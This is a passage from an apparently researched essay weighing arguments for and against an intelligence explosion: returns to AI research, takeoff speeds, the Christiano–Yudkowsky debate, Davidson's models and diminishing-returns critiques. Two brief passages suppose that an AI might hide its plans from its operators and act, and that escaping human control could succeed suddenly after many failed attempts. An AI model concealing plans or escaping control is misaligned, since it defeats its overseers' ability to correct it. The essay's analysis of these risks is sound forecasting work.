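Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. That range is for language models, the most relevant kind of software, so it supports the case for an explosion. But most studies measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on the computing power needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. Tadepalli's estimate gives most weight to the computing power needed to run models, and it is barely above 1.

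Changing the measure of research effort can also reverse the answer. Most estimates use the number of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the growth in staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, weighted by spending on each. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If effort grows with the staff of leading laboratories, by about 2.4 times a year, λ/β is 1.25. If it grows with the total stock of AI chips, by about 3.3 times a year, λ/β is 0.92. The true growth rate of effort should lie between these two, depending on how much research relies on experiments.

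On the other hand, the estimates may be too low, because the data mostly record efficiency, while many of the most valuable advances let models do things that earlier ones couldn't do at all. Eth and Davidson think these new capabilities matter more than efficiency does. If they are right, software has improved faster than the estimates imply. Researchers don't agree on the size of any of these corrections, so the evidence can't yet distinguish a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1.5. But it does show that returns within the ordinary range for software would be enough for an explosion, provided they held after AI took over the work.

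Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and that signals travel through the chips at a limited speed. λ/β would eventually have to fall as software approached such limits. Eth and Davidson don't know how far the limits are above the level of the first automated researchers.

### Retraining from scratch

Better algorithms often improve performance only when a new model is trained with them, and training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion. The other is that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. They respond to both by arguing that efficiency gains also shorten training runs and reduce the compute that experiments need.

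This answer depends heavily on how developers use the efficiency gains. Suppose each of the ten doublings in the earlier example needs a new training run, during which research stops, and the first run takes three months. If the runs never get shorter, they add 30 months in total. If each doubling of efficiency halves the length of the next run, they add just under six months. If developers instead spend half of each doubling on training larger, more able models, each run is about 29 per cent shorter than the one before, and retraining adds about ten months.

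Retraining is therefore more likely to delay a software explosion than to prevent one. But a developer can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a training run and to train a larger model. Training runs also can't keep getting shorter forever, and this limit greatly affects how the pace of progress changes over time.

### Partial automation, chips and the wider economy

The condition λ/β > 1 assumes that AI does all the research, so that 1 per cent more efficiency brings 1 per cent more research labour. While people still do part of the work, the effect is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply λ/β by two elasticities: how much AI's abilities rise when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and how much total research effort rises when those abilities rise by 1 per cent. The product is the loop strength. If it is above 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs.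 Suppose λ/β is 1.4, but a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by only half a per cent. The loop strength is then 0.7, and progress would slow down if the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

Chips would not really stay fixed, of course. Eth and Davidson hold them constant to see whether software is enough on its own. AI could also design better chips, and it could help to build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

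- about 50 per cent for software
- about 65 per cent for chip technology
- about 80 per cent for chip production

These judgements rest on qualitative arguments, but the order makes sense because ideas get harder to find, while a second factory can make as many chips as the first. The loop most likely to sustain itself is also the slowest, because building chip factories takes years. People would therefore have more time to respond to an acceleration driven by factories than to one driven by software.

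The loops also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where advances in one help research in the others and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would. If the model is simplified to resemble that of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up. For example, if software contributes 0.8 and the extra computing power and data that AI's earnings pay for contribute 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

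In one simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, which produces a singularity within six years. They also find that the result holds even if there are tasks AI can't yet do, so long as automation advances fast enough. These findings weaken the argument that diminishing returns in software alone will prevent an explosion. The six-year figure deserves less weight, because it marks when an equation reaches infinity.

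### Why the curve need not reach infinity

In the equation for AI labour, each gain in efficiency immediately helps produce the next. If λ is larger than β, the curve always reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this conclusion depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. Researchers design a change, test it, perhaps train a new model, and only then have a better system to work with.

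Suppose, for example, that a system's ability starts at 1 and its gain per unit of time equals the square of its ability. If improvement is continuous, its ability becomes infinite after exactly one unit of time. If it instead improves in rounds that each take one unit, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is much faster than exponential, but ability is still finite after every round.

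An infinite value by a fixed date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time must fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total length of the rounds finite. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 month, then a half, a quarter and an eighth of a month, and so on, meet the condition because they never add up to more than two months. If the rounds instead shrink to a half, a third and then a quarter of a month, and so on, their total length eventually passes any date.

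His other requirement is that the sum of the gains grows without limit. This is easy to meet, because even the same fixed gain in every round is enough. But however fast the gains grow, their sum can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. Whether it does therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds shorten.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that does meet the condition. It works like Yudkowsky's chip example, but with a longer first step. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

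Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can redesign the software around its underlying model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI a better researcher, so he expects improvements from such quick changes to run out soon.

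This is why he considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the default. In the equations that most modellers use, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in infinity, so they had no reason to distinguish it from a singularity. If improvement comes in rounds, growth is faster than exponential whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising. Reaching infinity requires a further condition that physical processes will probably violate.

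Much of the argument for an explosion still holds after this correction. Suppose each doubling in Solomonoff's example must take at least a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Computer speed never becomes infinite, but after less than four years it is growing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's result mainly undermines forecasts whose date is the point where a curve turns vertical.

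Ord suggests a different course for the explosion. It might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as software or intelligence nears some ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the best possible intelligence, because it might come from a particular kind of chip or a lack of training data. Growth in the fast stage is exponential only if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If the factor kept growing, growth would continue to accelerate even with rounds of fixed length.

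Ord argues that an explosion would be hard to detect early. If ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and this pattern continues, ability never reaches infinity, even though the early curve looks as if it will. A few months of rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence about what will happen later, and so is a measured λ/β slightly above 1. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, because how far these can fall matters so much. He also warns that a process with no acceleration could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, people would have a year to adapt to what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

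### Efficiency is not yet intelligence

In these models, rising efficiency means that the same chips can run more copies of the same researcher. Ord points out that an explosion in the number of copies is an explosion of labour, and that the economic models do not yet represent an explosion of intelligence. Eth and Davidson address this by counting a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This lets the equation cover both kinds of progress, but the historical data used to estimate λ/β are mostly about efficiency gains.

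Tadepalli objects to exchanging quantity for quality in this way. The usual equation implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of which are needed. In his model, AI progress consists of capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much work each unit of computing power produces on those tasks).

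He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks with less computing power, but people still have to finish the rest before research can advance. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips can't run any more AI researchers to do them.

Tadepalli then estimates a return for each part, with 1 as the threshold again. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the earlier table. He estimates the return on capability from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes slightly under half of that growth to software. He calculates from the range of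 task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could still do. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain and come from past data. Efficiency was the weaker part in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its rate of progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress in efficiency and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

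The result for capability is probably less secure than it looks, because it comes from 96 tasks and assumes that research has the same spread of task lengths. METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours, while a research project can last months and often has no clear measure of success. Ord similarly argues that a system's time horizon could become infinite if it stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it still couldn't learn as a person does. If judging which results to trust turns out to be much harder to automate than writing code, capability could be what holds progress back. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

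Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but Tadepalli's results suggest that looking at efficiency alone overstates the chance of an explosion. These views are compatible because they assume different starting points. Ord's lower bound is reasonable if AI can already do every research task, since extra intelligence can then only help. If some tasks still need people, Tadepalli's second condition applies, because extra copies of the AI can't do those tasks. Human-level AI as the singularity thesis defines it would be close to Ord's starting point.

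The loop could also speed up while AI improved little outside it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. AI might then get much better at mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check, but not at most other work. The acceleration might even stall within AI research. If two processes each account for half of a model's computation and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's computation would only double overall efficiency.

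## The case for a fast but continuous takeoff

How much warning people would get doesn't depend only on how quickly AI improves itself. Some researchers expect faster growth than any in history without a sudden break, because each generation of AI would change the economy before a much stronger one arrived. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*.

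### Christiano's test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, since any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it doubles.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. In an online debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano put recent world growth at 3 to 4 per cent, which doubles output in roughly 18 to 23 years. Even at 5.5 per cent, the figure he found for 2006–07, doubling would take 13 years. The research group AI Impacts points out that Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be a moderate one in Bostrom's terms. Christiano was also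 not certain that takeoff would be slow, and gave about a 30 per cent chance that the one-year doubling would come first.

### Why progress might stay continuous

Christiano's main argument for continuity is that weaker AI will do part of a job before stronger AI does all of it. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts small and doubles every year. When AI's contribution rises from an eighth of a unit to a quarter, total progress goes up by 11 per cent. In the year after AI's contribution matches that of humans, the total goes up by 50 per cent, so progress speeds up sharply, but over several years rather than overnight.

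Christiano expected the doublings to shorten after that, perhaps to six months and then three. But he thought AI should overtake people when it is improving at about the pace they set, before it can double its abilities in ten seconds. He argued that if one AI could achieve runaway improvement in a day, an AI that needed a month would have existed years earlier and done so first.

Competition is another reason to expect a continuous takeoff. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could transform industries, and the profits would have tempted someone to build it. Leading projects have also already made the easy improvements. A single trick may help a struggling team a lot, but it seldom improves the world's best system much, because AI has advanced mostly through many small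 gains.

Christiano used this to explain the leap made by AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He thought the leap happened because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. He expected the AI industry to invest trillions of dollars before AI reached human level, which would leave few such neglected problems.

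### A local jump or growth everywhere

The dispute goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades, as when gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. Yudkowsky expected a local jump, in which one project's AI would improve itself and outgrow the rest of the world before anyone could copy it. Christiano agrees with Hanson that growth will be broad, but expects it to take years instead of decades.

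In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that a system with most of the technology need not have most of the effect. He noted that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also thought Christiano was assuming an industry with no overlooked ideas left. In a large field, he argued, investors crowd into the directions that already look profitable, and the decisive invention may lie just outside them.

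This objection has some force, but it is hard to test because, after any breakthrough, one side can say that the field was crowded, and the other can define the field more narrowly and say that the winning idea was neglected.

Yudkowsky also argued that a smooth rise in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything might act. He made the same point about self-improvement with his reactor comparison, since a reactor behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones than when it leads to 0.999.

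The reactor's threshold need not come as a surprise, because anyone counting neutrons can see it approaching. Below the threshold, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out. The chain contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. A research loop with a strength just below 1 would likewise amplify whatever people put into it. How much warning this gives depends on how fast the strength rises. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month or even an hour, whereas Christiano expected years.

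### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains share nearly all of the human brain's design, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but they can also build nuclear power stations. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

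Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if general intelligence is valuable, they will build it as early as they can, when it is still weak or expensive, and then improve it. Yudkowsky answers that what evolution selected for makes no difference to which designs are possible. At least one design generalizes as widely as humans do, and developers could come across it before weaker AI had spread through the economy.

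Human evolution shows that such a design exists, but not that an industry searching for it would miss every weaker version. On this point, the language models of the 2020s have behaved more as Christiano expected, because they could attempt almost any written task well before they were good at most of them. Yudkowsky called their generality shallow in 2021 and thought a deeper kind might still come, and nothing since then has ruled that out.

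The comparison with chimpanzees can also support a takeoff that is both continuous and fast. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, observes that humans have much larger brains than chimpanzees but only one to two times as long to learn. When developers make a model three times larger, they usually also give it three times as much data. One ordinary increase in scale might therefore add more intelligence than the step from chimpanzee to human.

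### Davidson's measurable interval

In a 2023 report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Davidson expressed takeoff speed as a length of time instead of arguing over "fast" and "slow". The interval starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and would take less than a year to set up. Both points depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

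Davidson estimated this by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed possible. Evidence from biology suggested a distance of only ten to a hundred times, because a brain 10 per cent larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 120. Language models suggested a greater distance, because they seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much training to master some tests as others.

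The speed depends on how much AI helps along the way.

| What the calculation includes | Length of the interval |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple sum | About 8 years |
| Growing human investment, with more of the bottlenecks | About 12 years |
| The same, plus AI's help with research and the economy | About 5 years |
| The median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | About 3 years |

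AI's help matters so much because it starts long before full automation. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, people can move to the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human work limits output, the multiplier could reach 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64.

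Four-fifths of the simulated intervals lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own estimate had the same median of three years but a wider spread, and he expected AI to be far beyond human level less than a year after the interval ended. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be gradual and continuous but terrifying.

The simulations, published online as *Monte Carlo analysis*, gave a 74 per cent chance of a takeoff that Christiano would call slow. That may be too high, because the model assumes that businesses adopt AI as soon as it is ready. Davidson himself expected adoption to lag. He thought that if AI remained under control, it might take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of the economy's tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, even if it gained the ability to do those tasks in three.

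The model's forecast is now out of date. Its median dates were 2038 for 20 per cent automation and 2043 for full automation. It assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, while Eth and Davidson later settled on about six months. In the model, investors recognise AI's value around 2037, but spending was already rising steeply by the mid-2020s.

Newer models, including Davidson's later one with Houlden, concentrate on AI research itself. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses another successor, the AI Futures model. Under the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's central assumptions, takeoff in that model comes about two years after AI has made AI progress 1.2 times as fast. Davidson's lasting contribution is to distinguish continuity from speed. Even with no jumps, he gave a 15 per cent chance that the interval would last less than a year.

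### What each side expected to see first

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange looking for something to bet on before very powerful AI arrives. Their expectations differed in places, but they ended the exchange without agreeing on terms.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Very likely a year of 10 per cent growth before any catastrophe | Close to its usual trend until the end | Close to its usual trend |
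| Investment in AI | Hundreds of billions of dollars, then trillions | Trillions very unlikely, unless some hugely profitable use escapes regulation | Hundreds of billions a year |
| AI that writes code | Steadily more useful, with income perhaps doubling every year | No surprise if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two | Far more useful, after many successive releases |
| The leading project | Rivals close behind | Possibly an unusual prototype far ahead of everyone | Several companies close together |

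Christiano's predictions about investment and competition have held up better than Yudkowsky's, though he underestimated the pace. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. World output looks closer to Yudkowsky's forecast. He predicted that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's effects from showing up in growth figures, since a company that could design a vaccine in a day would still have to wait years for permission to sell it.

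Growth this fast could make Christiano's test fail even if AI never makes a sudden jump. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI develops gradually but is too small to affect total output until just before it takes over. A reply to the essay calculates the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff, assuming AI can replace human work one for one. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year as AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Output has already doubled over the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow.

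If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. By then the economy has grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed. Revenue is a rough guide to output, and growth rates usually fall as an industry gets larger. But if AI could do all cognitive work within four years, the economy would hardly have time to complete a four-year doubling first.

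AI has partly automated research since 2025, which fits the continuous view well. It gave researchers modest help before it could replace them. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that AI was speeding up AI progress by about a fifth, and the effect has grown since. This early use also makes one kind of sudden takeoff less likely. Christiano had said that a jump was very likely if people refused for years to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds, but AI companies have been using it.

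The jumps between models have been small by the standards of this debate. Davidson counted a jump as substantial only if it brought more than ten years of progress at once. Anthropic's Mythos model made about six months' progress in two months on the company's own combined score of many tests, while outside estimates put it in line with the existing trend on a similar score from Epoch AI.

This evidence is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he never denied that weaker systems would come before the dangerous one. If AI progress works like a nuclear reactor, partial automation would also occur below the threshold. OpenAI's burst of mathematical papers in October 2026 also shows how a gradual rise in ability can produce abrupt results. The company's models had been getting better at proofs for years, but a conjecture stays open until someone has a complete proof. Escaping from human control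 could be all-or-nothing in the same way, with many failed attempts changing little before one succeeds.

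## The case that self-improvement meets diminishing returns

Both sudden and continuous takeoffs require AI to keep improving itself well beyond human level. Many sceptics accept that AI will help to build better AI but expect the gains to shrink, because each discovery is harder to make than the last. If they are right, self-improvement would bring a burst of progress that slows down even without a ban or a disaster.

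Thorstad makes this case in the most detail. He first argues that very few things grow at an accelerating rate through many doublings, so people should think an intelligence explosion unlikely until they have strong evidence for it. He then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas get harder to find, slow steps limit the gains from speeding up others, physical and financial limits tighten, and ability rises far more slowly than the resources used to improve it.

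### Harder ideas

US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad concedes that such declines may not matter to research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge, but even a slow decline adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. If the first round makes AI 10 per cent more able, and each later percentage gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, AI will never exceed about seven times its starting ability, far short of the hundredfold rise in Chalmers's argument.

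Part of the historical decline in research productivity may have a cause that wouldn't affect AI. Ekerdt, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimates that the expansion of US research since 1960 drew in less able people and lowered the average ability of researchers by 37 to 53 per cent. Correcting for this shrinks the measured decline by the same proportion. A company can run a million copies of its best model without lowering their average ability, but roughly half of the decline would still need another explanation.

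A new drug doesn't help to discover the next one, so drug companies had to pay for every extra researcher, whereas better AI supplies the researchers itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that such a loop can exist but be too weak to cause runaway progress. Teachers train other teachers, and faster chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, but neither loop has run away. In the essay's example, a company that spends $10 million a year on making widgets pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost.

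These examples show that feedback isn't enough to cause an explosion, but the feedback in them is weak. Faster chips remove only a small part of what limits a chip designer, while human-level AI could do the designer's whole job.

In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. Using an economic model of self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

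Rising difficulty doesn't rule out a singularity, however. A comment under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the work. In Jones's equation, this happens with fully automated research whenever λ is larger than β.

Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. Opponents of the sceptics can argue that this provides more AI researchers for the same money. But the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which sceptics can cite in their favour. Which trend matters more depends on whether the cheaper systems can do the research that the leading ones need. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the self-improvement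 loop is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

### Slow steps and physical limits

Thorstad's argument about slow steps comes from a rule that computer scientists use to work out how fast a program can run. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If nine-tenths of the work becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job becomes about nine times faster. Even if that nine-tenths took no time, the speed-up would be only tenfold. In AI research, the slow tenth might be training runs, experiments or building chip factories.

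The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones behind the equation for ideas) builds a similar limit into a model of research in any field in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In it, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, so a thousandfold improvement at tasks AI already does may matter less than a modest improvement at one it can't yet do.

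This argument makes a stronger case that research speed has a limit than that research won't accelerate. Tenfold faster research would still be an enormous change. The share of research that stays slow isn't fixed either, because better researchers may learn more from each experiment or find a quicker one that answers the same question. A bottleneck would stop an explosion only if researchers couldn't find ways around it for a long time.

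The physical limits are easier to measure. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them onto a chip risks overheating it, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits will make hardware improvements slower and more expensive. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than today's data centres use. No one knows how much better than a brain a machine could be on the same power. A software explosion wouldn't need smaller transistors, at least at first.

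### Linear gains from exponential computing power

Thorstad's last reason is that computers' capabilities have grown much more slowly than their computing power. His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares performance with computing power in five fields. In chess, it covers programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power they used grew about a hundred-million-fold. In each field, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time computing power grew tenfold.

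| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo rating scale |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day temperature forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

If BP's computing power had stayed the same, its success rate in finding oil would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year, because the easier wells were disappearing.

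If intelligence works like these measures, each equal gain in intelligence requires ten times the resources of the last, so exponential growth in resources produces only steady progress. An intelligence explosion would require resources to grow much faster than exponentially.

But whether progress is linear depends on the units. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. The chess programs that improved linearly in Elo therefore improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true measure of chess ability, let alone of intelligence. Other scales have fixed limits, since a forecast error can't fall below zero and a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

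Thorstad anticipated this reply and invited advocates to supply a plausible measure that does rise exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is one. Its growth doesn't establish an explosion, since the computing power behind AI also grew exponentially over those years. The choice of units can't help either side much, because the feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, and neither Elo points nor degrees of temperature measure that.

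The chess result may also overstate the role of hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in performance to computing power. Yet they also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on a single desktop computer from 1994 would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to reach that level. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. The distinction matters because a software explosion would depend on gains from better software.

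### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, went further than Thorstad in a 2017 essay that called an intelligence explosion impossible. He argued that intelligence depends on a mind's body, upbringing and culture, and isn't a quantity inside the brain that someone can turn up at will. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that children who grow up outside human society don't develop ordinary human abilities. He also argued that people with exceptional IQs rarely have exceptional power over the world. In his view, civilization designs AI through its books, tools and institutions, and no single machine could take its place.

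Chollet also argued that civilization has been improving itself for centuries without an intelligence explosion. Although the number of scientists has grown enormously, he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. In an interview on the AI Podcast (*François Chollet*), he accepted that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

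Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that this didn't prevent humans from becoming far more capable. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and a genius is little evidence of what a different design could do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. An AI does need experience, but a few days of it may be enough to learn what takes people decades.

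Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly and blames the way people organize it. That explanation is convenient for him, but Chollet's measurement is also weak, because nobody has a unit for measuring the importance of discoveries in physics. The two disagree less about bottlenecks than they seem to. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but must run their experiments on ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. The bottleneck would then remove 95 per cent of the speed-up, but the remaining acceleration would still be enormous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

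Chollet's view that intelligence is a collective product also raises the question of how much is gained by combining many minds. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He blames their loss on the slowness of human speech and expects machines to cooperate better. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that AI agents also have trouble combining their abilities. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve more problems in a given time, but the benefit of adding agents shrinks very quickly on harder problems. If that holds for AI research, a million copies of a human-level researcher would add much less than the economic models assume. Naam admits that the data are thin, and many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

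### The apple-picking model

The philosophers made their arguments before AI could do research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) observe in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that by the spring of 2026, AI agents were already improving algorithms that experts had worked on for years, but that the agents' gains soon stopped. They compare the agents to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree.

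Suppose people can reach every apple on a tree and have picked half of those at each height, while a robot can reach only the lowest 40 per cent. The robot picks the rest of the low apples, which raises the total picked from 50 to 70 per cent. It can then do no more, and people have to pick the high ones that remain. In this model, a new generation of AI therefore gives a jump in progress, and then the pace falls back. Most other models represent knowledge as a single total, which is the same whether a robot has emptied the lower branches or a person has picked as many apples from all over the tree.

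Evidence from early 2026 fits the argument for diminishing returns well. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, made training 21 per cent faster, while two AI contributions saved about 1 per cent each. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by 11 per cent. He called the improvements real but not ground-breaking. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent's work on such problems is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and two agents were not worth twice as much.

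An explosion is still possible in this model, because in AI research the apples make the next robot taller. Suppose a new robot can reach 10 centimetres higher than the last, and the apples in that strip make its successor 8 centimetres taller. At that rate, the next gain is 6.4 centimetres, and the gains never add up to more than 50 centimetres. If the same strip adds 12 centimetres, each gain is larger than the one before. Self-improvement sustains itself only where the apples are dense enough that each doubling of an agent's time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation.

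The density of apples can vary with height, so a self-improvement loop that dies out at one level of ability might take off at another, or the reverse. Nobody knows how many apples hang above human height, because people have never picked any there. The model also leaves out the cost of experiments and the possibility that a deep human discovery creates new easy problems for AI.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changed

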